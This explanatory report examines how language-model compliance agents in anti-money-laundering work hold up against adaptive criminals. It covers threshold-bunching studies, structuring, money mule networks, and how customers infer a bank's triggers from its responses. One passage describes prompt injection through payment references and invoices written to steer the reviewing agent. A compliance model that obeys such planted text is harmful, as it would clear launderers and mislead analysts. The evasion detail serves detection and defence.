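# How AI compliance agents hold up against criminals who probe and adapt

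## How banks check customers, and what language model agents now do

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Most countries require banks and payment firms to help stop it, and the laws and controls for doing so are called anti-money laundering (AML). For know your customer (KYC) checks, a firm has to establish who its customers are, who owns them and what they want an account for, both at the start and later on. For screening, it compares customers and payments with sanctions lists, lists of public officials and news reports. For transaction monitoring, it searches account activity for patterns that suggest crime. When it suspects a crime, it files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. The amount laundered worldwide is large but poorly known. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial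 Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) cites a United Nations estimate of 2 to 5 percent of world output a year, or about $800 billion to $2 trillion.

Much of this work consists of collecting records from separate systems, reading them and writing up the result, and banks have begun to use language models for it. A compliance agent is a language model with tools that carries out KYC, screening or alert investigation and recommends or takes a decision. The tools are software functions, such as a query to the transaction ledger or a web search. The model writes a request, the software runs it, and the result is added to the model's input. That input can therefore contain both the bank's policies and the customer's own words.

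### The parts of a compliance agent

OnePay, an American financial technology firm, has published a description of the agent that investigates its AML alerts. A platform opens a case whenever an alert fires, then handles queues, timeouts and retries. The agent itself is a loop in which the model picks up the case, decides what to look up, and calls tools until it has enough information for a report. A library of compliance policies supplies the procedures, risk thresholds and typologies (descriptions of how a kind of laundering works, which authorities also publish). These are included in the model's instructions, so changing a policy changes the agent's reasoning without any change to the code. An audit log records what data the agent pulled and how it reached its recommendation.

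An early version of OnePay's agent had looser instructions, and it skipped data sources or jumped to conclusions. The firm then required the agent to gather the internal data, analyse it without fetching more, search the open web and write the report, in that order. When the agent misapplied a policy, the cause was almost always an ambiguity in the policy.

Other designs divide the work further. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for drafting suspicious activity reports in which conventional classifiers first rank the likely types of crime. A planning agent then starts specialist agents to examine, for example, payment speed, country risk or the wording of customer messages. Other agents fetch news and sanctions data, write the draft and check it against the rules. A privacy layer masks names before any data reaches an outside model. The team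 chose this design after giving raw case data directly to GPT-4 and Claude 3, which handled simple cases but invented interactions and transactions in complicated ones. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are a weak guide to how agents perform in 2026. The architecture is more informative, because compliance agents often sit on top of older detectors, and a criminal who evades those detectors may never be referred to the agent.

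### One customer, from application to closure

Suppose a man named Paul Renner applies for a business account. He writes that his company buys and resells used phones, but he will use the account to move the proceeds of an online shopping fraud for someone else. Renner and his bank are fictional, and the bank uses agents at more steps than most real banks do.

The first agent handles the identity check. It reads the application form, a photograph of Renner's passport, a selfie, the company's registration papers and a paragraph about the expected business. Its tools check the document for signs of forgery, compare the faces and query the company register. It can approve, refuse, ask for another document or pass the case to a person. Renner supplies nearly everything the agent reads, and even the register consists largely of what company founders have filed. Under traditional KYC, passing this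 check once could help a criminal for a long time. Nie and colleagues describe customer profiles that firms rarely updated after onboarding, with risk ratings that could stand unchanged for years.

The next step is screening, in which a search tool returns a sanctioned person with a similar name and two news articles about a Paul Renner. The agent compares the list entry and the articles with the details in the application. It has to judge whether the sanctioned person or the man in the news is the applicant, and whether the news matters. Researchers have begun to test language models on this kind of judgement. Renner controls the personal details he gave and can publish things about himself and his company on the web, but he can't influence the sanctions list.

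Transaction monitoring begins once the account opens. Language models usually do little of this work, because there are too many payments and the checks are too simple to need them. Rules and statistical models check every payment for signs such as cash deposits above $10,000 or money that leaves as soon as it arrives. Renner chooses the amounts, the dates and, to a degree, the counterparties. He also writes the payment references, short free-text notes that the rules may ignore but an agent may read later.

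In the sixth week a dozen payments from strangers come in and leave again within hours. A rule fires, and a triage agent receives the alert. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, set out what such an agent reads:

- the alert itself, with the rule or score that triggered it;
- the transactions around it, as a sequence or a network;
- the customer's KYC profile and earlier alerts;
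- the bank's policies and typologies;
- past cases and how they ended.

A retrieval tool selects a small bundle of evidence from these, and the model has to cite items from the bundle for each main claim. It then recommends that the bank dismiss the alert, monitor the account or escalate, gives its confidence, and proposes next steps such as requesting missing information. Renner made the transactions and supplied most of the profile. He can't influence the policies, but he may have influenced some of the past cases, since his own earlier alerts may be among them.

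The agent escalates, and the bank asks Renner for invoices. He sends some. The investigation agent then works through phases like OnePay's. It loads the customer profile and the full ledger, compares the behaviour with typologies and thresholds, searches the web for the company and its trading partners, and writes a report with a recommendation. Renner wrote the invoices, the covering explanation and the company's website. He cannot easily supply the other side's version of events, such as a complaint from one of the defrauded shoppers.

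A human analyst reads the report and decides that the bank should file a SAR. According to Naik and colleagues, a bank in the United States has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting the suspicious activity, or 60 in total if it has not identified a suspect. The SAR names the subject, dates and classifies the activity, and includes a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. The bank keeps the supporting records for at least five years. An agent can draft the narrative from the investigation file, and the analyst corrects and submits it. What Renner said and sent appears in this draft only as the agent describes it.

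Some weeks later the bank reviews the relationship and closes the account. An agent may assemble the file for that review from the ledger, the alerts and the correspondence. The file includes Renner's letters, but by then it also includes a lot of material he did not write.

### How far banks have gone by late 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), based on a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, gives the most recent official figures for Britain. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the survey's full questionnaire had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents support human decisions. 46% of firms had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more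 than 9% expected to be using agents for sensitive activities, such as approving customer outcomes, within the coming year. The most common kinds were office productivity and coding agents, and DIGIT gives no separate figure for compliance.

In a global survey for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) found that 52% of financial firms were piloting or using some kind of AI for AML and KYC, with 24% in full deployment. It also found that 52% were piloting or using agents for some purpose, with 23% of all firms beyond the pilot stage. These figures don't show how many firms use agents for compliance, because a bank with a ten-year-old scoring model for payments and a new coding agent would count in both groups without having a compliance agent.

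The direct evidence comes from individual firms. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says agents have halved the time it needs to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, American Banker). According to CFOtech US, BMO and Amalgamated Bank are helping the banking software company FIS and the AI developer Anthropic build an investigation agent. These examples show that banks want such agents and that some already use them. FNBO's figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether its investigations got better or worse.

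At OnePay, a human analyst makes the final decision in every case. The strength of this safeguard depends on how often analysts disagree with the agent, which OnePay does not report. An analyst who reads a finished report sees the evidence the agent selected. If analysts accept nearly all recommendations, a criminal who can sway the recommendation can usually sway the decision too.

### The adversary's loop

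Renner's account lasted a few months, but he can still use what he learned from it. He made an attempt, saw how the bank responded, and can adjust his next attempt, under another name or through an associate. He does not need to know how the bank's software works. He only needs to see the bank's responses, and a bank cannot serve customers without responding to them. Probing means making an attempt in order to learn what a control lets through, so a prober cares more about seeing the response than about keeping the account.

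| Step | What the customer sees | What he can infer | What he cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Approval, refusal or a request for another document | Whether this set of documents was good enough | How close the decision was |
| Screening | A delay, or a question about a name or date of birth | That his details resembled somebody's | Which list or article matched |
| Transaction monitoring | The payment goes through, or the bank holds it | Whether the pattern caused an immediate block | Whether an alert fired anyway |
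| Investigation | A request for invoices or an explanation | That recent activity drew attention | Which rule fired, and what the agent recommended |
| SAR | Nothing | Nothing directly | That the report exists |
| Closure | A letter and the loss of the account | That the bank's tolerance ran out | Which payment or document decided it |

The replies differ in how much they reveal. An approval or refusal at account opening comes quickly and is based on a small set of documents, so the applicant can tell fairly well what led to it. A closure comes late and follows dozens of payments, any of which might have been the cause. A request for documents lies somewhere between, and it is the reply an agent can most easily send more often, because asking takes almost no effort. Torres and colleagues list it among the agent's standard next steps. A precise question helps an honest customer, but it also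 helps Renner narrow down what the bank noticed.

The SAR row is empty because the bank has to keep the report secret from its subject. Naik and colleagues note that this makes drafting harder, because the narrative has to be clear without "tipping off" the person it describes. The secrecy also makes silence ambiguous. If Renner answers the bank's questions and then hears nothing, he can't tell whether the bank cleared the alert as harmless or reported him and left the account open. A criminal who takes silence for success could go on using a pattern that the police are already reading about. However, the secrecy covers little beyond the report. Criminals can still see held payments, questions about invoices and account closures, and someone who runs many accounts can compare which of them survive.

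In the triage design by Torres and colleagues, the system tests whether the agent's stated reasons are its real ones. It makes small, plausible changes to a case, such as removing one risky counterparty, and checks that the recommendation and the cited evidence change accordingly. The output lists the minimal changes that would have altered the result. Auditors need this list, but it is also what a criminal probing the system tries to reconstruct, so it should never appear in anything a customer receives.

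### Behaviour, evidence and text

Renner can change his behaviour by moving the money in smaller amounts, more slowly or through more accounts. He can change the evidence, meaning the documents, websites and explanations that are supposed to show who he is and what he did with the money. He can also change the text itself, choosing wording meant to steer the model regardless of the facts. The extreme form of this is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

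A single invoice can involve all of these. The payment behind it is behaviour, and a false description of the goods is evidence. A sentence addressed to the reviewing software is text in the sense meant here, even if every figure on the invoice is true.

These tactics differ in how much they burden the criminal and in the traces they leave. Changed behaviour usually makes laundering slower or more expensive, because moving money in small amounts through many people takes longer and means paying more helpers. It also leaves traces in the bank's own ledger. Each piece of false evidence takes some effort to produce, and the bank can check it against sources the customer does not control. Manipulative text takes almost no effort to repeat and need not change any payments, so a system that monitors only transactions can miss it.

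Banks have decades of experience with the first two kinds of change, but nearly all of it comes from rules, statistical models and human reviewers. Conclusions about how a language model agent handles these changes are therefore mostly inferences from older systems. The inference is fairly safe where the agent depends on an older detector for its alerts, since a payment that triggers no alert never reaches the agent. It is less safe for forged evidence. A model that reads every page and checks each claim against the web might do better than a hurried clerk, or it might accept a fluent story more readily. Instructions hidden in text, such as a payment reference, had no real counterpart under threshold rules, because those rules compare numbers and don't interpret text.

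### Counting errors when crime is rare

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, and recall is the share of truly bad cases that the detector flags. A false positive is a harmless case that the detector flags.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to criminals. Its monitoring flags 80 of the criminals and 1,000 innocent customers. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and precision is 80 out of 1,080, or about 7%. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of innocent customers, but 93% of its alerts are false because innocent customers far outnumber criminals. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of the accounts.

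Real systems look much like the invented bank. Nie and colleagues report that confirmed suspicious cases make up under 1% of all transactions. They also report false positive rates of over 95% for rule-based systems and under 3% for one combination of learned models. These two rates are comparable only if they are shares of the same total. In the invented bank, the same detector's false positives are 1% of innocent customers and 93% of alerts.

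Suppose the bank adds a triage agent, which clears 900 of the 1,000 false alerts and, by mistake, 10 of the 80 true ones. The analysts' queue shrinks from 1,080 cases to 170, and precision rises from 7% to 41%, but recall falls from 80% to 70%. The bank notices the shorter queue on the first day but not the ten missed criminals, because they are among the 910 cleared cases that nobody plans to reopen.

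Torres and colleagues report that their agent's decisions to escalate scored 0.62 on F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. They used public synthetic data because banks cannot share real records. The launderers in this data follow patterns set by the simulator and do not respond to the bank's replies, so the score does not measure how the agent performs against criminals who adapt.

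If 40 of the 80 criminals detected at the bank without the agent found a way past the monitoring, recall would fall by half, to 40%. The number of alerts would fall from 1,080 to 1,040, a drop of less than 4%, which is well within normal monthly variation. A manager watching the number of alerts would see nothing unusual, and no report could show the fall in recall, because the bank does not know how many criminals it has.

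### Label delay

To notice such a fall, the bank would have to learn which of its past decisions were wrong, and it learns this late. The time between a transaction and reliable knowledge of whether it was criminal is called the label delay, after the labels (criminal or harmless) that detection models learn from.

For payment fraud, the delay is often weeks, because a victim eventually reads a statement and complains. With laundering, no victim is watching Renner's account. His suspicious payments came in the sixth week, the bank had up to 30 days from detection to report them, and the SAR recorded only a suspicion. A conviction might confirm that suspicion years later, if one ever comes, and the bank may not hear of it.

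Renner, meanwhile, knew on the day of each payment whether it had gone through. If each attempt gives him an answer within a day and the bank needs 90 days for a reliable label, he can complete about 90 rounds of trial and adjustment before the bank learns anything certain from the first. In that case, a model that the bank retrains on confirmed cases learns how criminals behaved three months ago. When criminals change their behavior to beat a detector, the resulting shift in the data is called adversarial drift. Some monitors look for such shifts directly in the data, before any labels arrive.

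Cleared cases are a bigger problem than cases whose labels arrive late, because without a complaint or an audit they may never get a true label. They stay on file as "harmless". An agent like the one by Torres and colleagues, which retrieves past cases to help it judge new ones, could then treat a wrongly cleared alert as a precedent for clearing the next one.

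## Cash deposits split to stay below a reporting threshold

Banks can detect one kind of adaptation without labeled data. When a rule applies only above a fixed amount, people who want to avoid it keep their payments just under that amount, and counting payments by size reveals the surplus there. The best-known such rule is the American requirement to report large cash transactions.

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Congress passed the underlying law, the Bank Secrecy Act, in 1970, and the Treasury set the amount in 1972. According to *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on a recent extension of the rule, a report contains the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation, and the kind of identification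 shown. The reports go into a database that law enforcement can search. Banks file them whether or not they suspect a crime, so a busy supermarket may trigger one every week.

JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* describes the reporting threshold as more than $10,000 in total cash in one day, so deposits made on the same day are added together. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report, but one who makes the same deposits on Monday and Tuesday does not.

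The second customer may still be structuring despite that gap. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a published reply to an enquiry, defines structuring as breaking up transactions to evade the reporting and record-keeping rules. Deposits made on separate days, at several branches or by several people all count if the customer arranged them that way to evade the rules.

Structuring is an offence even when the money is lawful. Suppose a woman sells her car for $18,000 in cash and deposits it in two parts on different days because she doesn't want the government to have a record. She has committed the offence, even if she owes no tax on the money. She would not have committed it if she had split the cash only because she was nervous about carrying so much at once. The offence depends on her purpose because the law protects the reports, and investigators could not rely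 on the database if anyone with lawful cash could opt out of it.

A bank can see the two deposits but not why the customer made them separately. If they total $5,000 or more and the bank suspects the customer is trying to evade the cash report, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR). A customer who splits a deposit may therefore avoid a routine report but prompt a confidential one that describes them as a suspect.

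In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators addressed deposits near the reporting threshold in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*, a transaction at or near $10,000 is not suspicious in itself, and a bank does not have to report it without some reason to suspect evasion. Many banks had apparently been reporting more than this required. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* quotes a Treasury under secretary who considered the time and money spent reporting legitimate businesses for structuring inefficient and unnecessary.

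Launderers could learn this threshold without probing because the government had published it. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) dates the problem to the mid-1980s, when criminals were visibly splitting large sums to avoid the reports. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986, 14 years after the Treasury set the threshold.

### The bunching test

Each extra deposit takes time and gives the bank another chance to notice something. Jensen and colleagues describe the launderer's problem as a trade-off between the time spent on extra deposits and the risk of detection. Someone who knows the threshold will make each deposit as large as possible without crossing it, so structured deposits should pile up just below it. Economists call this bunching and first studied it in tax data, where reported incomes cluster below the point at which a higher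 rate begins.

An analyst tests for splitting by estimating from neighbouring amounts how many deposits a band just below the threshold should contain, then comparing that with the actual number. Suppose a bank sorts a year of cash deposits into bands of $500. It counts 620 deposits between $8,000 and $8,499, 580 in the next band and 540 in the one after that. The count falls by 40 per band, so the band from $9,500 to $9,999 should contain about 500. The bank finds 650, which is 150, or 30%, more than expected.

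If the deposits were independent of one another, an excess that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Their number would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. For an expected count of 500, the standard deviation is about 22.4, so an excess of 150 is about 6.7 standard deviations.

Real deposits are less independent than that, because the same shops make deposits every week. If every customer in the band made five similar deposits, the standard deviation would be about 50, and the same excess would be only 3 standard deviations. People also like round numbers, so deposits can cluster around any round amount. A careful analyst therefore repeats the test at amounts with no legal meaning, such as $8,000.

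Even a large excess doesn't identify who is structuring. The bank in the example knows that about 150 of the 650 deposits are probably there because of the threshold, but not which ones. If it flagged all 650 as structuring, only about 23% of the flags would be correct. Some of those 150 deposits would belong to people like the woman with the car, who have broken the law on reporting but have no criminal money.

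The amount of structuring can also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. Launderers with access to a restaurant or a car wash can mix their cash with its takings, so they don't need to split deposits. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash*, a 2024 conference paper, hypothesized that when such businesses closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, launderers would be pushed towards structured deposits into the accounts of money mules.

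### A secret threshold at a Danish bank

Banks also set their own secret thresholds. A payment above one raises an alert, which an officer reviews. Keeping the thresholds secret depends on the staff, and Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees who helped criminals launder money. The researchers wanted to know whether launderers had learned the thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. If so, the bank's transactions should bunch below the thresholds.

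The researchers analyzed about 50,000 type A and 250,000 type B transactions from 2019, each type with its own alert threshold. They do not disclose the types, to protect the bank. They sorted the amounts into bins on a logarithmic scale, fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold, and extended the curve across the bins near it. Their measure adds the surplus below the threshold to the shortfall above it, both relative to the curve, and expresses the total as a percentage of all transactions. They then resampled the data 10,000 times and counted a result as evidence of structuring only if at least 95% of the recalculated values were above zero.

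To find out how much structuring this method could detect, they first ran it on artificial data with similar statistics. When they split 0.5% of the transactions into smaller ones, all three versions of the test detected it in both types. At 0.1%, the test missed it in type A, but two of the three versions detected it in type B, where the splitting replaced 249 large payments with 554 smaller ones.

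None of the five versions detected structuring in the real data. The closest result was a type B estimate of 0.12%, with a lower limit just under zero.

This is good evidence for type B but weaker evidence for type A, because the curve fitted the real type A data badly. In one version, the estimate was −0.46% on artificial data without structuring and rose to 1.05% when 0.5% of transactions were split. The same version gave −3.22% on the real data. If a leak had raised that estimate by the same amount, about 1.5 points, it would have stayed well below zero and the test would still have detected no structuring.

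Jensen and colleagues had a second check for type A, because Spar Nord abolished that threshold in 2020 or 2021. They compared the amounts in the last month under the threshold with those in the same period a year later. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two curves showing what share of transactions falls below each amount. If launderers had been staying under the threshold and then stopped, the curves should differ. The p-value was 0.2579, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Two months of data gave nearly the same result. Longer periods did show a difference, but they included part of a Covid-19 lockdown, which Jensen and colleagues consider the more likely cause.

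The check is not sensitive enough to support the type A result. At about 4,000 transactions a month, the usual version of the test detects a difference between the curves only when it reaches about 3 percentage points, and structuring of 0.5% of transactions would shift them by far less. The check also depends on launderers learning that the threshold had been removed. Someone with a leaked number from 2019 might have continued to keep deposits below it for years.

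Even with better data, the bunching test would find only people who know the exact threshold and keep their amounts just below it. A launderer who only suspects that a threshold exists may stay far below it and cause no bunching. Spar Nord also had other rules and models that could flag smaller payments, which gave launderers another reason to stay well below the threshold. The absence of bunching is therefore evidence against a leak, but we can infer little from it about how much structuring took place.

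### A public threshold at cryptocurrency exchanges

The result differs where customers know the threshold. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, recommended that cryptocurrency exchanges screen customers who make transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Screening includes collecting and verifying the customer's identity. Some countries adopted the threshold, some required exchanges to screen everyone, and some had no rules by the summer of 2020. *How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) used these differences as a natural experiment.

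Nershi collected about 150 million trades from the public data feeds of 66 exchanges between 1 July and 3 September 2020. The final sample covered 22 exchanges where customers traded Bitcoin or Ethereum for ordinary currencies. For each group of exchanges, Nershi counted trades in bins of 10 dollars or euros and fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out the 100 units just below the threshold. Nershi then measured how many more trades fell in that range than the curve predicted, and repeated the procedure at 500 and 1,500, where no rule applied, as a placebo test.

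Exchanges that screened only above the threshold showed significant bunching below it in five of six combinations of cryptocurrency and currency. Exchanges that screened everyone and unregulated exchanges showed no excess below 1,000, and their customers had nothing to gain by staying under that amount. Most tests at placebo amounts also found no excess, though some at 500 did, which Nershi attributes to the large number of small trades on those exchanges.

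By the paper's formula, the effect is smaller than Nershi's description suggests. Nershi describes most of the estimates as two to three times more transactions than expected, and the one for Bitcoin and yen as eight times more. But the formula divides the excess in the band below the threshold by the expected count of one average bin, and the band is ten bins wide. An estimate of 3 therefore means that the whole band was about 30% fuller than expected, as in the worked example above. The excess is still a lot of money. Nershi puts it at between $8.6 million and $246.8 million in Bitcoin trades over the two months, depending on the currency.

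The comparison between countries can't rule out that the exchanges differed in some other way. The British Virgin Islands offer a partial check, because their regulator introduced the $1,000 threshold on 10 July 2020, while Nershi was collecting data. Nershi compared exchanges there with unregulated ones before and after that date, sorting all trades within $250 of the threshold into $10 bins. Each bin would hold 2% of these trades if they were evenly spread. After the change, the share in the bin just below $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points for Bitcoin and 3.4 for Ethereum, relative to the unregulated exchanges. There was no similar rise just below $500 or $1,500.

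The data cover only nine days before the change, too few to establish that the two groups had been moving in parallel. Nobody knows how quickly the exchanges began enforcing the rule, and Bitcoin trades already showed some bunching before the change, perhaps because customers expected it. Nershi calls the comparison supporting evidence, not a definitive result. Still, it suggests that customers adapted within weeks, long before a bank or exchange could have learned from investigations which of them were criminals.

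The records contain no customer names, so they don't show who these customers were, or whether one person split a large trade or many people made small ones. Screening was free, and customers had to go through it only once before they could trade any amount. Avoiding it makes most sense for someone who doesn't want to be identified, such as a criminal or a person who doesn't trust exchanges with their documents.

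The exchanges knew who their customers were and were supposed to respond to the bunching. All FATF members that regulated them also required a risk-based approach, which means a firm has to look for its own risks and act on them as well as apply fixed rules. FATF guidance lists transactions structured to avoid reporting as a warning sign. The bunching still persisted through the two months, and Nershi concludes that the exchanges had failed to deal with it.

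Together, the two studies are consistent with the idea that people adapt to a threshold, and so cluster just below it, only when they know what it is. They don't prove this, because Danish bank clients in 2019 and cryptocurrency traders in 2020 differ in many ways besides what they knew. A better test would follow the same customers as a secret threshold became public.

### Lower thresholds along the southwest border

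A changing threshold is a better test than a fixed one, and the United States recently changed one. In 1988 Congress allowed the Treasury to order extra cash reports in a particular area, because launderers were dealing in amounts below $10,000. FinCEN used this power against drug cartels in March 2025. Its order applied to money services businesses, which cash cheques, sell money orders and transfer money, often for people without bank accounts.

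| In force | Cash amounts to report | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April to 9 September 2025 | More than $200, up to $10,000 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| 10 September 2025 to 6 March 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Adds two Arizona counties and more of Texas |
| 10 March to 2 September 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Adds further counties in Arizona and New Mexico |
| 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Texas and New Mexico only |

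FinCEN (2025) said it raised the threshold to $1,000 to target illicit transactions while reducing the burden on legitimate businesses. Courts had already intervened by then, after Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego, sued over the $200 order. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction by two votes to one, holding that the order was probably a general rule, which FinCEN could not issue without public consultation. The injunction covered every California business in the listed ZIP codes, and FinCEN's later orders exempted those businesses, so the $1,000 threshold never took effect for them. The shop's lawyers at the Institute for Justice note in *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) that the September 2026 order leaves out California and Arizona and that a similar Texas case is before another appeals court.

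The only figures on how customers responded are in the court record, and they cover customers who left, not customers who split their transactions. In the one week that the order applied to Novedades, the shop lost about 50 to 60% of the customers who heard the new rules from the owner. Another San Diego business reported the same share, and businesses in Texas reported similar declines. Some customers told the owner of Novedades that they would go to a shop in a ZIP code the order did not cover, and one such shop was a five-minute drive away.

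The figures come from businesses that were suing the government, and they cover a very short period. They also don't measure crime. Many of the shop's customers have low incomes and come to cash a pay cheque, and they were afraid of ending up on a list of criminals. But the pattern makes sense, because with a threshold of $200, splitting a week's wages would take several visits, and a five-minute drive is easier.

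The Treasury had foreseen this in 1989 and planned to send such orders privately to the affected businesses, because otherwise "criminals merely will move on to another non-targeted branch". FinCEN published the border orders anyway and listed every ZIP code. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), the current order, states that its terms are not confidential. It also encourages businesses to file voluntary SARs about customers who evade the $1,000 threshold, because filing is mandatory only from $2,000.

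Nobody appears to have published a count of transactions by amount under these orders. It would be unusually informative because the threshold changed twice. In Texas, transactions should have bunched just below $200 from April 2025, then shifted to just below $1,000 after September. In Arizona, where only the $1,000 threshold applied, they should have bunched just below it from autumn 2025 and spread out again after September 2026. Businesses in neighbouring ZIP codes would serve as the comparison, and a rise in their trade would show how many customers had switched to them.

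FinCEN's database holds reports only of transactions at or above the threshold. When the threshold rose to $1,000 in September 2025, the database stopped receiving reports of transactions just below $1,000, the range that people splitting cash to avoid reporting would now use. A full count of those transactions exists only in the businesses' own records.

### When an agent judges by context

American policy may be moving away from a fixed amount as the main test. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer. A compliance agent can weigh that kind of context, but we can only infer how criminals would adapt to such an agent, because all the evidence on bunching just below a threshold comes from fixed amounts.

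Suppose a monitoring rule fires because a café owner has made nine cash deposits of between $8,800 and $9,900 in a month. The agent reads the customer's profile, last year's deposits and the café's card receipts. A real café that usually deposits around $9,300 would sometimes go over $10,000 after a good weekend. If this café's deposits often come close to $10,000 but never exceed it, and its card receipts suggest a much smaller business, the agent has the reason to suspect evasion that the regulators' guidance requires. If the deposits rise and fall with the card receipts, the agent can clear the alert.

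A bank that uses such an agent still has to report cash above $10,000, and a rule with a secret threshold may still determine which customers the agent reviews. Bunching below either amount would mean the same as before. The agent may also be less flexible than it looks, because a model given a dollar figure in its instructions may treat it as a hard limit. OnePay's policy library, for example, includes risk thresholds. A bank can check for this by changing only the amounts in a test case and seeing whether the recommendation changes at the policy's figure.

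When the agent does weigh context, it may escalate a deposit from one customer but not the same deposit from another, and repeated runs on the same case may disagree. This variation should make it harder to learn what triggers escalation. A clear result from a fixed threshold would rule out a whole range of amounts, whereas each result here is only one sample of how often the agent escalates. To distinguish a pattern that the agent escalates 40% of the time from one that it escalates 60% of the time, an observer would need roughly 95 attempts at each, even if the bank revealed every decision. In practice, banks don't reveal every decision, and that many attempts would leave their own trail of records.

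However, a criminal can succeed without mapping the boundary, by finding one combination of amounts, business type and explanation that passes and repeating it through other people's accounts. If several banks used the same model with similar instructions, a combination that worked at one might work at the others. The deposits would then cluster around a similar explanation rather than a similar amount, so counting deposits by size would miss the pattern.

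A version of the bunching test could still work if the bank measured distance from the agent's own boundary. The bank would take a sample of cleared cases, raise the deposits in each by small steps with everything else unchanged, and find the point at which the agent escalated in half of its runs. If customers are not adapting to the agent, the distances between their real deposits and that point should be smoothly spread. Too many cases just short of it would suggest that some customers had learned where that point was.

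The test is affordable but not trivial, since running 2,000 cases at ten amounts each, five times per amount, would take 100,000 runs of the agent. It varies only the amount, so it could miss a customer who adapted the explanation for the deposit instead. Honest customers may also produce some bunching, because a shopkeeper who has twice had to send invoices may learn which deposits bring no questions. Changing the model would help separate the possible causes of the bunching, because customers who had adapted to the old agent should cluster near the old boundary, at least until they learned the new one.

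A bank has to run whichever test it uses across all its customers. An agent investigating one alert sees one café with nine deposits, none suspicious on its own. The 150 surplus deposits in the worked example would reach it, if at all, as dozens of separate cases. The cryptocurrency exchanges had the discretion to act on such a pattern but left it in place. An agent's discretion won't help either unless somebody counts the deposits across all customers and gives it the result.

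## Money mule networks and accounts opened to order

The café's nine deposits all went into one account. A launderer with more money to move spreads it over other people's accounts, so no single customer's file shows the whole pattern. The account owners are called money mules, whether or not they know that someone is using their accounts to move criminal money. Paul Renner, the fictional phone dealer, was one. His employer would have needed many more mules and would have expected banks to close some of their accounts.

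The most detailed official description of money mule networks concerns Chinese groups that launder drug cash for Mexican cartels. FinCEN published an advisory and a statistical analysis about them in August 2025.

### From drug cash to bank deposits

Currency laws in Mexico and China created the business, according to FinCEN (2025). Since 2010 Mexico has limited the dollar cash its banks may accept, generally to $4,000 a month per person, so cartels struggle to deposit their US drug cash at home. China lets its citizens convert only about $50,000 worth of renminbi a year, so wealthy people who want more dollars look for them elsewhere. The networks buy dollars from the cartels and sell them to these customers.

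Suppose a cartel has $100,000 in cash in Los Angeles. A member of the network collects it, and a partner in Mexico pays the cartel almost the same value in pesos, often within minutes. The network then finds someone in China who wants dollars to buy a house in California. The buyer pays renminbi, plus a large fee, into an account in China that another partner controls, and the network hands over the dollars in the United States, so no money crosses a border. The partner in China can sell the renminbi to importers in Mexico who owe money to Chinese suppliers, which gives the network pesos to pay the next cartel.

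The networks make most of their profit from the buyers in China, so they can charge the cartels very little. According to an indictment quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss in *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, the networks charge 0.5 to 2% of the sum, while traditional launderers charge 5 to 10% or more.

American banks become involved mainly when mules deposit the cash, either in accounts they were told to open or in ones they already had. The mules then send transfers or buy cashier's cheques, which a bank draws on its own funds. Some spread the cash over several branches to avoid the report that banks must file on cash deposits over $10,000. Others deposit large sums in one visit and let the bank file it. The report names the mule but not the people who supplied the cash, which may be why a network that treats accounts as disposable does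 not mind. Counting deposits just below the threshold would miss the mules who make large deposits.

FinCEN describes the networks as compartmentalised and based on trust, with no clear hierarchy. Brokers arrange the exchanges, couriers carry cash, and mules supply accounts. Some networks also recruit bank employees or place their own members in banks. The networks often recruit students, partly because student visas restrict the paid work they can do, and some students don't understand that the work is illegal.

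### What 137,153 reports contain

FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* identifies 137,153 reports filed by financial firms from 2020 to 2024 that probably concerned these networks. The reports covered about $312 billion in suspicious activity.

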